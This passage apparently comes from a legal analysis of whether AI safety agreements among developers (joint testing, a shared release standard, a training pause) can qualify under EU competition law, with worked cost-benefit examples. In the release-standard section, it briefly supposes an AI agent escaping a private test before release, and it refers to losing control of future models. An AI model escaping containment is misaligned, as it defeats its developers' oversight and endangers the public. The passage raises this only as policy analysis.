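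Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* summarised the antitrust chief's position in its headline, and reported that she had also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Neither point is a ruling on safety agreements, but an official who thinks competition reduces risk will probably be sceptical at first of a claim that restricting competition would reduce it further.

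There are good reasons for her view. If several companies supply AI models, a hospital can switch when one model fails, and a single hidden fault is less likely to affect every power company at once. Rivals have an interest in exposing each other's weaknesses. Competition also prevents any one company from controlling a technology that governments and businesses depend on. Such control would be dangerous even if the technology worked perfectly.

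Hua and Belfield add that responsible development is "an essential competitive parameter" for AI companies, meaning that they compete on it. They cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused the data of millions of Facebook users, as evidence that irresponsible companies can suffer severe commercial damage. But Facebook's revenue kept growing strongly after the scandal, so the example is better evidence that customers get angry than that they leave.

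According to the race-to-the-bottom reply, most of this is right but does not cover the worst dangers. Having several suppliers protects a hospital if one of them fails, but it does not protect anyone from an engineered virus, because a person who wants to make one needs only the available model with the weakest safeguards. For that kind of risk, each additional company is another chance for something to go wrong. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that companies may have some profit motive for safety, if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but that fierce competition can distort the balance between the costs and benefits of safety.

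Both sides are probably right about different risks. Competition protects reasonably well against faults that customers notice and against one company gaining too much power, but poorly against rare disasters that one careless developer can cause for everyone. A developer who relies on Article 101(3) should therefore name the particular danger and explain why competition does not already reduce it. The general claim that competition is bad for safety is too broad to be true, and officials are unlikely to believe it.

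### The objection that safety pacts protect the leaders

European developers responded more bluntly to the calls for a slowdown. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* that the French developer Mistral accused some incumbents of "using this moment to consolidate their market position". Mistral objected to regulation that would favour those incumbents over their competitors, and said the risks had been clear for months. Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss privacy software company, called the American proposals "totally self-serving". The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could clearly see the self-interest in making everyone behind the leaders slow down.

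Officials in Washington were suspicious too. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. A company that fears a race could sincerely ask for both, since it would accept either way of ending the race, but a company trying to keep competitors out would make the same requests.

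A training pause among the leading companies would make it easier for others to compete, at least at first, because it binds only the companies that sign it. Mistral could spend the six months catching up. The European companies' complaint about being kept out is much stronger against rules that also affect companies outside the agreement. If large customers or governments began to insist on the release standard, a small developer would have to pass a test that its biggest competitors had written, and pay for it from much lower revenue. Ben Brooks of Black Forest Labs, a German AI start-up, told Reuters that enforcing a gap between large labs and new entrants through "arbitrary thresholds" would discourage open innovation at or near the frontier.

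The help that a pause gives outsiders is also a problem for the developers, because the reduction in risk shrinks as outsiders catch up. A pause that covers too few companies mostly changes who builds the dangerous model, but covering all of them would remove much of the competition that Article 101 exists to protect. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the company would not slow down. The authorities would therefore have to assess a pause on the assumption that at least one European developer kept going.

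Mensch also described the American safety debate as a cover for his rivals' negligence. If he is right, this matters legally, because a company that caused an accident through its own carelessness can fix the problem alone, and a benefit that each party could achieve alone does not depend on the agreement. The developers would need to distinguish the faults that better management would have prevented from those that persist because of the race.

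Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made the most useful criticism for anyone drafting an agreement. He called it "regulatory capture" when a few large companies decide what is dangerous, choose the inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. An agreement can address this by having a public body define the danger and appoint the inspectors, and by giving smaller companies a say in the test. Felstead suggests that developers could also share computing power for safety work, which would help smaller ones that cannot afford much testing. Opponents of a slowdown can still support cooperation on safety. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thought it was time to accelerate, but he endorsed Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside AI companies.

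The critics have interests as well. Mistral is behind and wants to catch up, and Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, called the debate irrelevant for European firms because they first had to close the technological gap. Germany's digital ministry considered it unrealistic to stop AI development, given Europe's need for digital sovereignty. These are serious industrial concerns, but they have very little bearing on whether a lower chance of a disaster is a benefit. An authority should treat them as evidence about the harm to competition and look elsewhere for evidence about danger.

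### What scholars of AI cooperation conclude

Hua and Belfield are among the few scholars to have applied the four conditions to AI cooperation in EU law. When they explain the second and third conditions, they ask whether a less restrictive alternative could achieve the "ethical or safety benefits" and whether those benefits outweigh harm to consumers, such as higher prices.

They therefore treat safety as a benefit that can count under Article 101(3). But they do so while explaining the law, and they do not discuss the argument that a benefit must take an economic form. A developer can cite them as evidence that competition lawyers find the idea natural, but not to answer a sceptic who rejects it. They also published in 2021, before the Commission's more generous guidance on sustainability agreements and before *European Superleague*.

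Their most practical point is that the parties' contributions should be complements, not substitutes. Incident data are complementary almost by definition, since each developer has records only of its own accidents. A developer with strong biologists and another with strong security researchers could also design a better set of tests together than either could alone.

Hua and Belfield also discuss more drastic ideas, including an "Assist Clause", under which a company would stop competing with a rival that is close to building transformative AI and start helping it. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its charter. Hua and Belfield accept that such a clause could effectively require a company to shut down, but say that the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify the sacrifice. This gives companies a reason to make the promise, but it does not establish that the promise meets the first condition,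 because Article 101(3) weighs the effect on customers, not the company's sacrifice.

Felstead's 2025 paper on US law covers cooperation between developers that ranges from joint testing and incident sharing to a pause when a model crosses a safety threshold. He argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation, even when the fear is unfounded, and recommends new legislation or official guidance. Anthropic had already made a similar request in 2024, when it told a US government agency that regulators should explain which forms of safety coordination current antitrust laws permit.

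To show why cooperation is valuable, Felstead quotes the preamble to the Commission's 2023 block exemption for research and development. It states that joint research is most likely to promote "technical and economic progress" when the parties contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. The sample developers probably could not use this exemption, because it generally excludes competitors with a combined market share above 25%. But the Commission made the exemption under Article 101(3), so the passage is some evidence of how the Commission understands progress. The passage helps the testing agreement more than the other agreements, because the consumer benefits the Commission expects are better products, quicker launches and lower prices.

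The American analysis is of limited use on the first condition. Hua and Belfield compare Article 101(3) with the "rule of reason", the American name for the weighing that US courts apply to most agreements, but there are important differences:

| | US rule of reason | Article 101(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the test comes from | Judges developed it | The Treaty contains it |
| Benefits that count | Benefits to competition | Improved production or distribution, or technical or economic progress |
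| Most harmful agreements | Courts condemn them without weighing | Can qualify in principle |
| Who must prove the case | The burden moves between the parties | The companies must prove all four conditions |

An American court that rejects a safety argument may be deciding only that safety is not a benefit to competition, which would leave open whether it counts as progress under Article 101(3). Felstead's 2026 article on pauses is more useful to European lawyers where it deals with facts, such as how much commitment and verification a pause needs, because those facts are the same in the United States and Europe.

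Two other American writers, Hanley and Rao (2026), call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they propose a way to structure safety talks until there is real leadership in Washington. Like Loozen and Peeperkorn, they see private coordination as second best to public rules.

### Legislating instead, as the EU did for farmers

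Supporters of both readings can agree that legislation would be better. Article 210a of Regulation 1308/2013, the main EU law on agricultural markets, shows what such legislation might look like. It sets special rules for sustainability agreements that farmers make with each other or with companies further along the supply chain, such as dairies and supermarkets.

The restrictions must still be indispensable to exceeding the legal standard, but the parties do not have to prove an efficiency gain or that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. They do not need prior approval, but they can ask the Commission for an opinion, which it must give within four months of receiving a complete request. An authority can still order changes to an agreement or stop it if necessary to prevent the exclusion of competition.

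The EU legislature listed the public goals that count, rather than leaving farmers to decide. The list covers environmental protection, lower pesticide use, animal health and welfare, and reducing the danger of antimicrobial resistance. This last goal is surprisingly similar to AI safety. Resistant bacteria can kill people who have never bought meat from the farm where the bacteria developed, and a farmer who uses fewer antibiotics bears the cost while everybody shares the benefit. The legislature evidently thought that competitors could reasonably cooperate against such a danger.

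Opponents of the broad reading can argue that Article 210a would have been unnecessary if Article 101(3) already covered these goals. But Article 210a also frees farmers from the fair share condition, which is often a greater obstacle for benefits that reach the whole public, so its existence is weak evidence of what "progress" means.

A similar rule for AI could list the dangers it covers, require a standard stricter than the AI Act, and give the Commission a short deadline for its opinion. It would need stronger safeguards than the agricultural rule because a few developers supply most of the market for advanced AI, whereas farmers are numerous and often have little bargaining power against their buyers. At a minimum, the AI rule should give outsiders access to the standard and have a public body choose the evaluator.

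A legislative exemption from the competition rules would also need a legal basis. Article 42 TFEU provides a special power over agriculture, but the Treaty has no equivalent for technology, and it is uncertain how far the Council could go under Article 103 without contradicting the Treaty. It would be simpler to put the safety standard in the AI Act, so that developers had to meet it whether or not their rivals agreed.

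Neither course is fast. The Commission proposed the wider reform of agricultural law in June 2018, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in December 2021, three and a half years later. Amodei warned of a dangerous swarm of AI agents in the next 6 to 12 months.

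## A worked assessment of three AI safety agreements

Until legislation arrives, developers have to assess their own agreements. In *European Superleague Company*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that laudable objectives do not excuse the parties from proving "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains" that make up for the harm to competition. A developer can test its claim by answering the same questions about each agreement:

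1. What exactly is the benefit?
2. How does the agreement cause it?
3. What would happen without the agreement?
4. Who gains?
5. Does enough of the benefit count on the narrow reading, and on the broad one?

The AI Act already requires each developer to assess and reduce systemic risks, so developers cannot answer the third question by assuming a world without testing. A developer that signs the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) runs lighter tests throughout a model's development and a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. A developer that has not signed must meet the Act's duties in some other way.

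### The testing agreement

The parties to the testing agreement should claim that they find and repair dangerous faults sooner. This claim is narrower than "safer AI", but an official can check it against dated reports.

According to Lawfare, joint testing can avoid "blind spots unique to individual labs". The benefit depends on whether the companies also keep their own tests. Suppose, hypothetically, that two developers' tests each miss 20% of dangerous faults, and that the misses are independent. Putting a model through both tests would miss only 4% of those faults. If both companies instead replaced their own tests with a common one that also missed 20%, they would both miss the same faults.

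The parties therefore cannot claim both the full saving and the full safety benefit, because the duplicate tests they would drop to save money are also how they avoid blind spots. Incident reports do not involve this trade-off, since no company can duplicate a rival's accident.

Some of this cooperation already happens. Felstead cites a 2025 pilot in which Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models. He also cites an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025, and notes that very few of its details are public. The parties can claim only what their new agreement adds, so they would have to tell the authority what they share now.

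The Code raises the baseline further, because its signatories accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art in managing risk. If pooled testing improves the state of the art, each company may soon have to match the new methods anyway. The developers can answer that the better methods would not have existed without the agreement. This answer is good for the first year or two but becomes weaker later.

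Customers gain from agents that have fewer faults, and the public gains from fewer accidents and less misuse. The agreement probably meets the first condition on either reading. The narrow reading leaves out much of the protection for the public, but the agreement harms customers so little that the developers do not need to rely on that protection.

### The release standard

The release standard lowers the chance that a model with a dangerous capability reaches the public before its safeguards work. It produces this benefit only if the test detects the danger and the developer would otherwise have released the model.

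Suppose the developers submit 20 models in a year and four fail. If the companies' own assessments would have stopped three of those four, the standard stopped only one additional model, and a developer who attributes all four to the standard overstates the benefit fourfold. If the test failed that additional model wrongly, the standard delayed a harmless model without reducing risk.

The standard also does not prevent harm that a model causes before its release. An agent can escape from a private test months before its developer wants to sell it. Such accidents are a good reason to share incident data, but they do little to support a common release test.

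Without the agreement, each signatory of the Code would still apply its own limit, so the common pass mark adds safety only where it is stricter than that limit. The parties should therefore compare the two for each developer. The pass mark may change a great deal for one developer and nothing for another.

Most of those who gain are members of the public. Customers get a more reliable model, but they wait longer for it. The standard probably fails on the narrow reading if the delays are long, but it can succeed on the broad reading if the developers have good evidence about the models their own assessments would have let through.

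### The training pause

Defenders of a pause need to prove that it lowers the chance that people lose control of the models companies train afterwards. They usually cite the extra time a pause provides, but that time is a benefit only if somebody uses it.

If nothing else changes, a six-month pause only postpones the danger by six months. The delay is worth something, but the later models are just as dangerous as they would have been, and possibly more so, because the sample contract does not stop the parties from buying chips during the pause. The first models after it could therefore be a bigger leap than usual, with less warning for safety researchers.

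The sample pause ends after six months, regardless of what has been learned by then. Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for a pause more closely linked to safety. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have investigated the danger and met defined safety thresholds.

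The strongest argument for the pause is that it would not happen without an agreement. According to Felstead, tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused. The parties can cite this as evidence, although it does not show that a pause would have made anyone safer.

The European Commission expects companies to discount future benefits, and requires larger benefits the longer customers have to wait for them. This counts against a pause, because customers would bear its cost immediately, while much of the protection might come years later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, €1 billion of harm avoided in ten years' time is worth about €744 million today.

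The pause also needs a larger benefit than the other agreements because it restricts competition more. It almost certainly fails on the narrow reading, since customers lose better models and get little in return. The broad reading would count the benefit in principle, but the sample contract gives the developers too little to prove it with. They would have a better case if the pause ended only when safety research had met a stated goal.

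### The results side by side

| | Testing agreement | Release standard | Training pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Companies repair dangerous faults sooner | Fewer dangerous models reach the public | Lower chance of losing control of later models |
| Link to the agreement | Direct | Direct, but only for models that developers would otherwise have released | Indirect, because it depends on how companies use the time |
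| Without the agreement | Each company tests alone and shares a little | Each company applies its own limit | Training continues |
| Who gains | Customers and the public | Mainly the public, while customers wait | Mainly the public, while customers go without better models |
| Narrow reading | Probably passes | Probably fails if delays are long | Almost certainly fails |
| Broad reading | Very probably passes | Probably passes with good evidence | Could pass in principle, but probably not on these terms |

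An agreement that meets the first condition must still give customers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions and leave enough competition in the market.

### A numerical example for the release standard

The choice of reading matters most for the release standard. The following example, which uses invented figures, shows why.

One outside evaluator runs a common test, so the developers no longer pay for several similar ones. This pooled testing saves them €100 million a year. The standard also reduces the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost €500 billion from 1.0% to 0.8%. The expected gain is the fall in probability multiplied by the cost of the disaster:

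(0.010 − 0.008) × €500 billion = €1 billion a year

Customers in the AI market would suffer 5% of the loss, so their share of the expected gain is €50 million, but delayed releases cost them €300 million a year.

The narrow reading counts the saving and the customers' share, while the broad reading counts the saving and the whole expected gain.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on tests | €100 million | €100 million |
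| Lower expected harm | €50 million | €1 billion |
| Benefit that counts | €150 million | €1.1 billion |
| Cost of delay to customers | €300 million | €300 million |
| Benefit minus cost | −€150 million | +€800 million |

The facts are the same in both columns, so whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends only on which reading is used. On the narrow reading, two-thirds of the benefit is a saving on tests, which would be just as large if there were no danger.

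The result is fragile, however. Suppose that the standard still removes a fifth of the danger, but that the danger is ten times smaller or ten times larger than the developers think:

| Yearly chance of disaster | Benefit on the narrow reading | Benefit on the broad reading | Which exceeds the €300 million cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.1% to 0.08% | €105 million | €200 million | Neither |
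| Falls from 1.0% to 0.8% | €150 million | €1.1 billion | Only the broad reading |
| Falls from 10% to 8% | €600 million | €10.1 billion | Both |

The choice of reading therefore changes the outcome only in the middle case. Experts on AI risk can easily disagree by a factor of ten, so two honest economists could use the same method and reach opposite conclusions. The Commission had much more room for error in *CECED*, where it put the benefit to society at more than seven times the cost to buyers, than it would have here, where the ratio on the broad reading is less than four.

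Officials will not be able to settle the disagreement quickly from experience. Ten years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of whether the standard worked, because the probability of that outcome is about 90% if the yearly chance of disaster is 1.0% and about 92% if it is 0.8%.

It is more useful to calculate how far the yearly chance of catastrophe must fall for the benefit to equal the cost. The answer is 0.04 percentage points on the broad reading and 0.8 points on the narrow one. An official can then ask whether the evidence supports a reduction of at least 0.04 points, without deciding whether the true figure is 0.1 or 0.3. The developers can add that the CJEU lets courts consider an industry's particular characteristics when these are decisive. A range with clear assumptions seems a reasonable way to quantify a danger that has never happened, unlike a single confident number.

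The customers' share is also open to argument, so the developers have a lot to gain from a careful estimate of who their customers are. If customers would suffer 20% of the loss instead of 5%, their part of the expected gain rises to €200 million, which just covers the cost without counting benefits to anyone else. The 5% might include only customers' losses as users of AI, such as lost data and interrupted service. Under the Commission's more generous approach to collective benefits, the developers could try to add what the same people would lose as members of the public.

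The broad reading has a different weakness, which is that a developer could justify almost any restriction by pointing to a large enough disaster. If the disaster would cost €50 trillion instead of €500 billion, a fall in its probability of 0.0004 percentage points is enough to cover the cost of the delay, and nobody could measure such a small change. An authority that accepts the broad reading should therefore insist on evidence that the agreement reduces the danger, however bad the disaster would be.

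### How claims fail, and how to spot it

**The benefit is only the companies' own saving.** An official can ask whether anyone else would notice if the saving disappeared. In one of the European Commission's hypothetical examples, cereal producers agree to stop using oversized boxes. Packaging, which makes up 6% of the wholesale price, becomes about 10% cheaper. The wholesale price falls by around 0.5%, so nearly the whole saving reaches the shops that buy the cereal. If developers save €100 million on tests but their prices stay the same, they need to show that customers gain in another way, such as from earlier repairs.

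A safety claim may amount to saying that competition is harmful. One test is to replace "AI models" with "lifts" or "aircraft". If the argument still works, it is probably an argument against competition in general. "Commercial pressure makes companies cut corners", for example, applies to every product that can hurt someone. In the 1978 case about engineers, the US Supreme Court called the public safety defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts. An EU authority is unlikely to be more sympathetic. The developers need to name a particular danger that one company cannot profitably reduce alone, and explain how the agreement changes that.

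**The law already requires the measure.** The simplest check is to compare each clause of the agreement with the AI Act and cross out whatever the Act already requires. A promise to test models for biological risks before release would mostly be crossed out, but a promise to let a rival's biologists run the test would remain. The European Commission reasons that companies do not need an agreement to do what the law already obliges each of them to do. It makes an exception for agreements that aim at a substantially higher standard, or that reach the legal one faster or more cheaply where the law leaves room for this. Although the Code is voluntary, a developer that has signed it would still have to explain why it would break its own promise unless its rivals made the same promise to each other.

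Developers outside the pact can undo the gain, so a claimed gain is suspect if it is based only on what the parties stop doing, without considering who does it instead. The European Commission describes a "waterbed effect" in emissions trading, where one company's cut in pollution frees allowances that another company can use, so total pollution stays the same. Something similar could happen during a training pause if the parties rented their idle chips to an outside developer, or if their engineers left to join one. Anthropic warned, in an essay that Felstead quotes, about a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

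How much a developer outside the agreement matters depends on the danger. Pollution adds up, so an agreement that covers 90% of washing machines can deliver roughly 90% of the benefit. Accidents with AI agents add up similarly. But an agreement covering 90% of the market could achieve very little against engineered pathogens if the remaining developer sells an equally capable model without safeguards. The parties should therefore estimate the effect of outsiders separately for each danger, rather than assume that their market share measures their share of the risk.

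### A weak and a strong statement of the same benefit

Suppose the developers want to defend the release standard because it makes biological attacks less likely. A weak statement might read:

> The parties are committed to safety. Unchecked competition forces responsible developers to release models before they are ready. By adopting a common standard, the parties will end this pressure, protect humanity from catastrophic risks and save €100 million a year.

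This gives an official very little to assess. The parties' commitment is not an objective benefit, and firms in any industry could make their complaint about competition. They do not name a danger, describe what each of them already does, or mention developers outside the agreement. The only figure they give is for a saving with no clear connection to humanity's safety.

A strong statement makes a smaller claim. The facts in this one are invented, and its figures match the numerical example:

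The standard reduces the chance that a model sold in the EU helps a person without scientific training to make a dangerous pathogen. A public institute designed the test and set the pass mark. It tested all 20 models that the parties released in the past two years, and three failed, although each had passed its developer's own assessment under the AI Act. The developers needed between five and nine weeks to repair these models, and the standard would have kept them off the market for that time. One developer outside the agreement sells advanced models in the EU. The institute found that this developer's best model lacks the capability, and will test its new models as they appear. The parties estimate that the standard lowers the yearly chance of a €500 billion disaster by between 0.05 and 0.3 percentage points. They have published their method and do not claim benefits from safeguards that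 the AI Act already requires. At the lower figure, the expected gain to the public is €250 million a year. Together with a €100 million saving on tests, this exceeds the €300 million that delays cost customers. Customers also avoid sudden interruptions, such as when one developer had to withdraw its model for 11 days after release.

The test of past models is the most persuasive part, because it identifies dangerous models that the companies' own assessments let through. It also helps the companies meet their burden of proof. In *European Superleague Company*, the CJEU explained that companies can meet that burden if their evidence requires a convincing answer and the other side does not give one. An authority can dismiss the weak statement in a sentence, but to reject the strong one it would have to find fault with the test, the estimate or the account of the outside developer.

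It could well do so. Three failures are a small sample, and finding a dangerous capability in a test does not show how often anyone would use it. At the lower estimate, the margin is only €50 million, so a slightly longer delay would remove it. The statement also depends on the broad reading, because most of the €250 million is the value of protecting people who are not customers. A cautious developer would separately estimate what its customers gain from more reliable models and fewer interruptions, and shorten the delay if those gains did not cover the cost.
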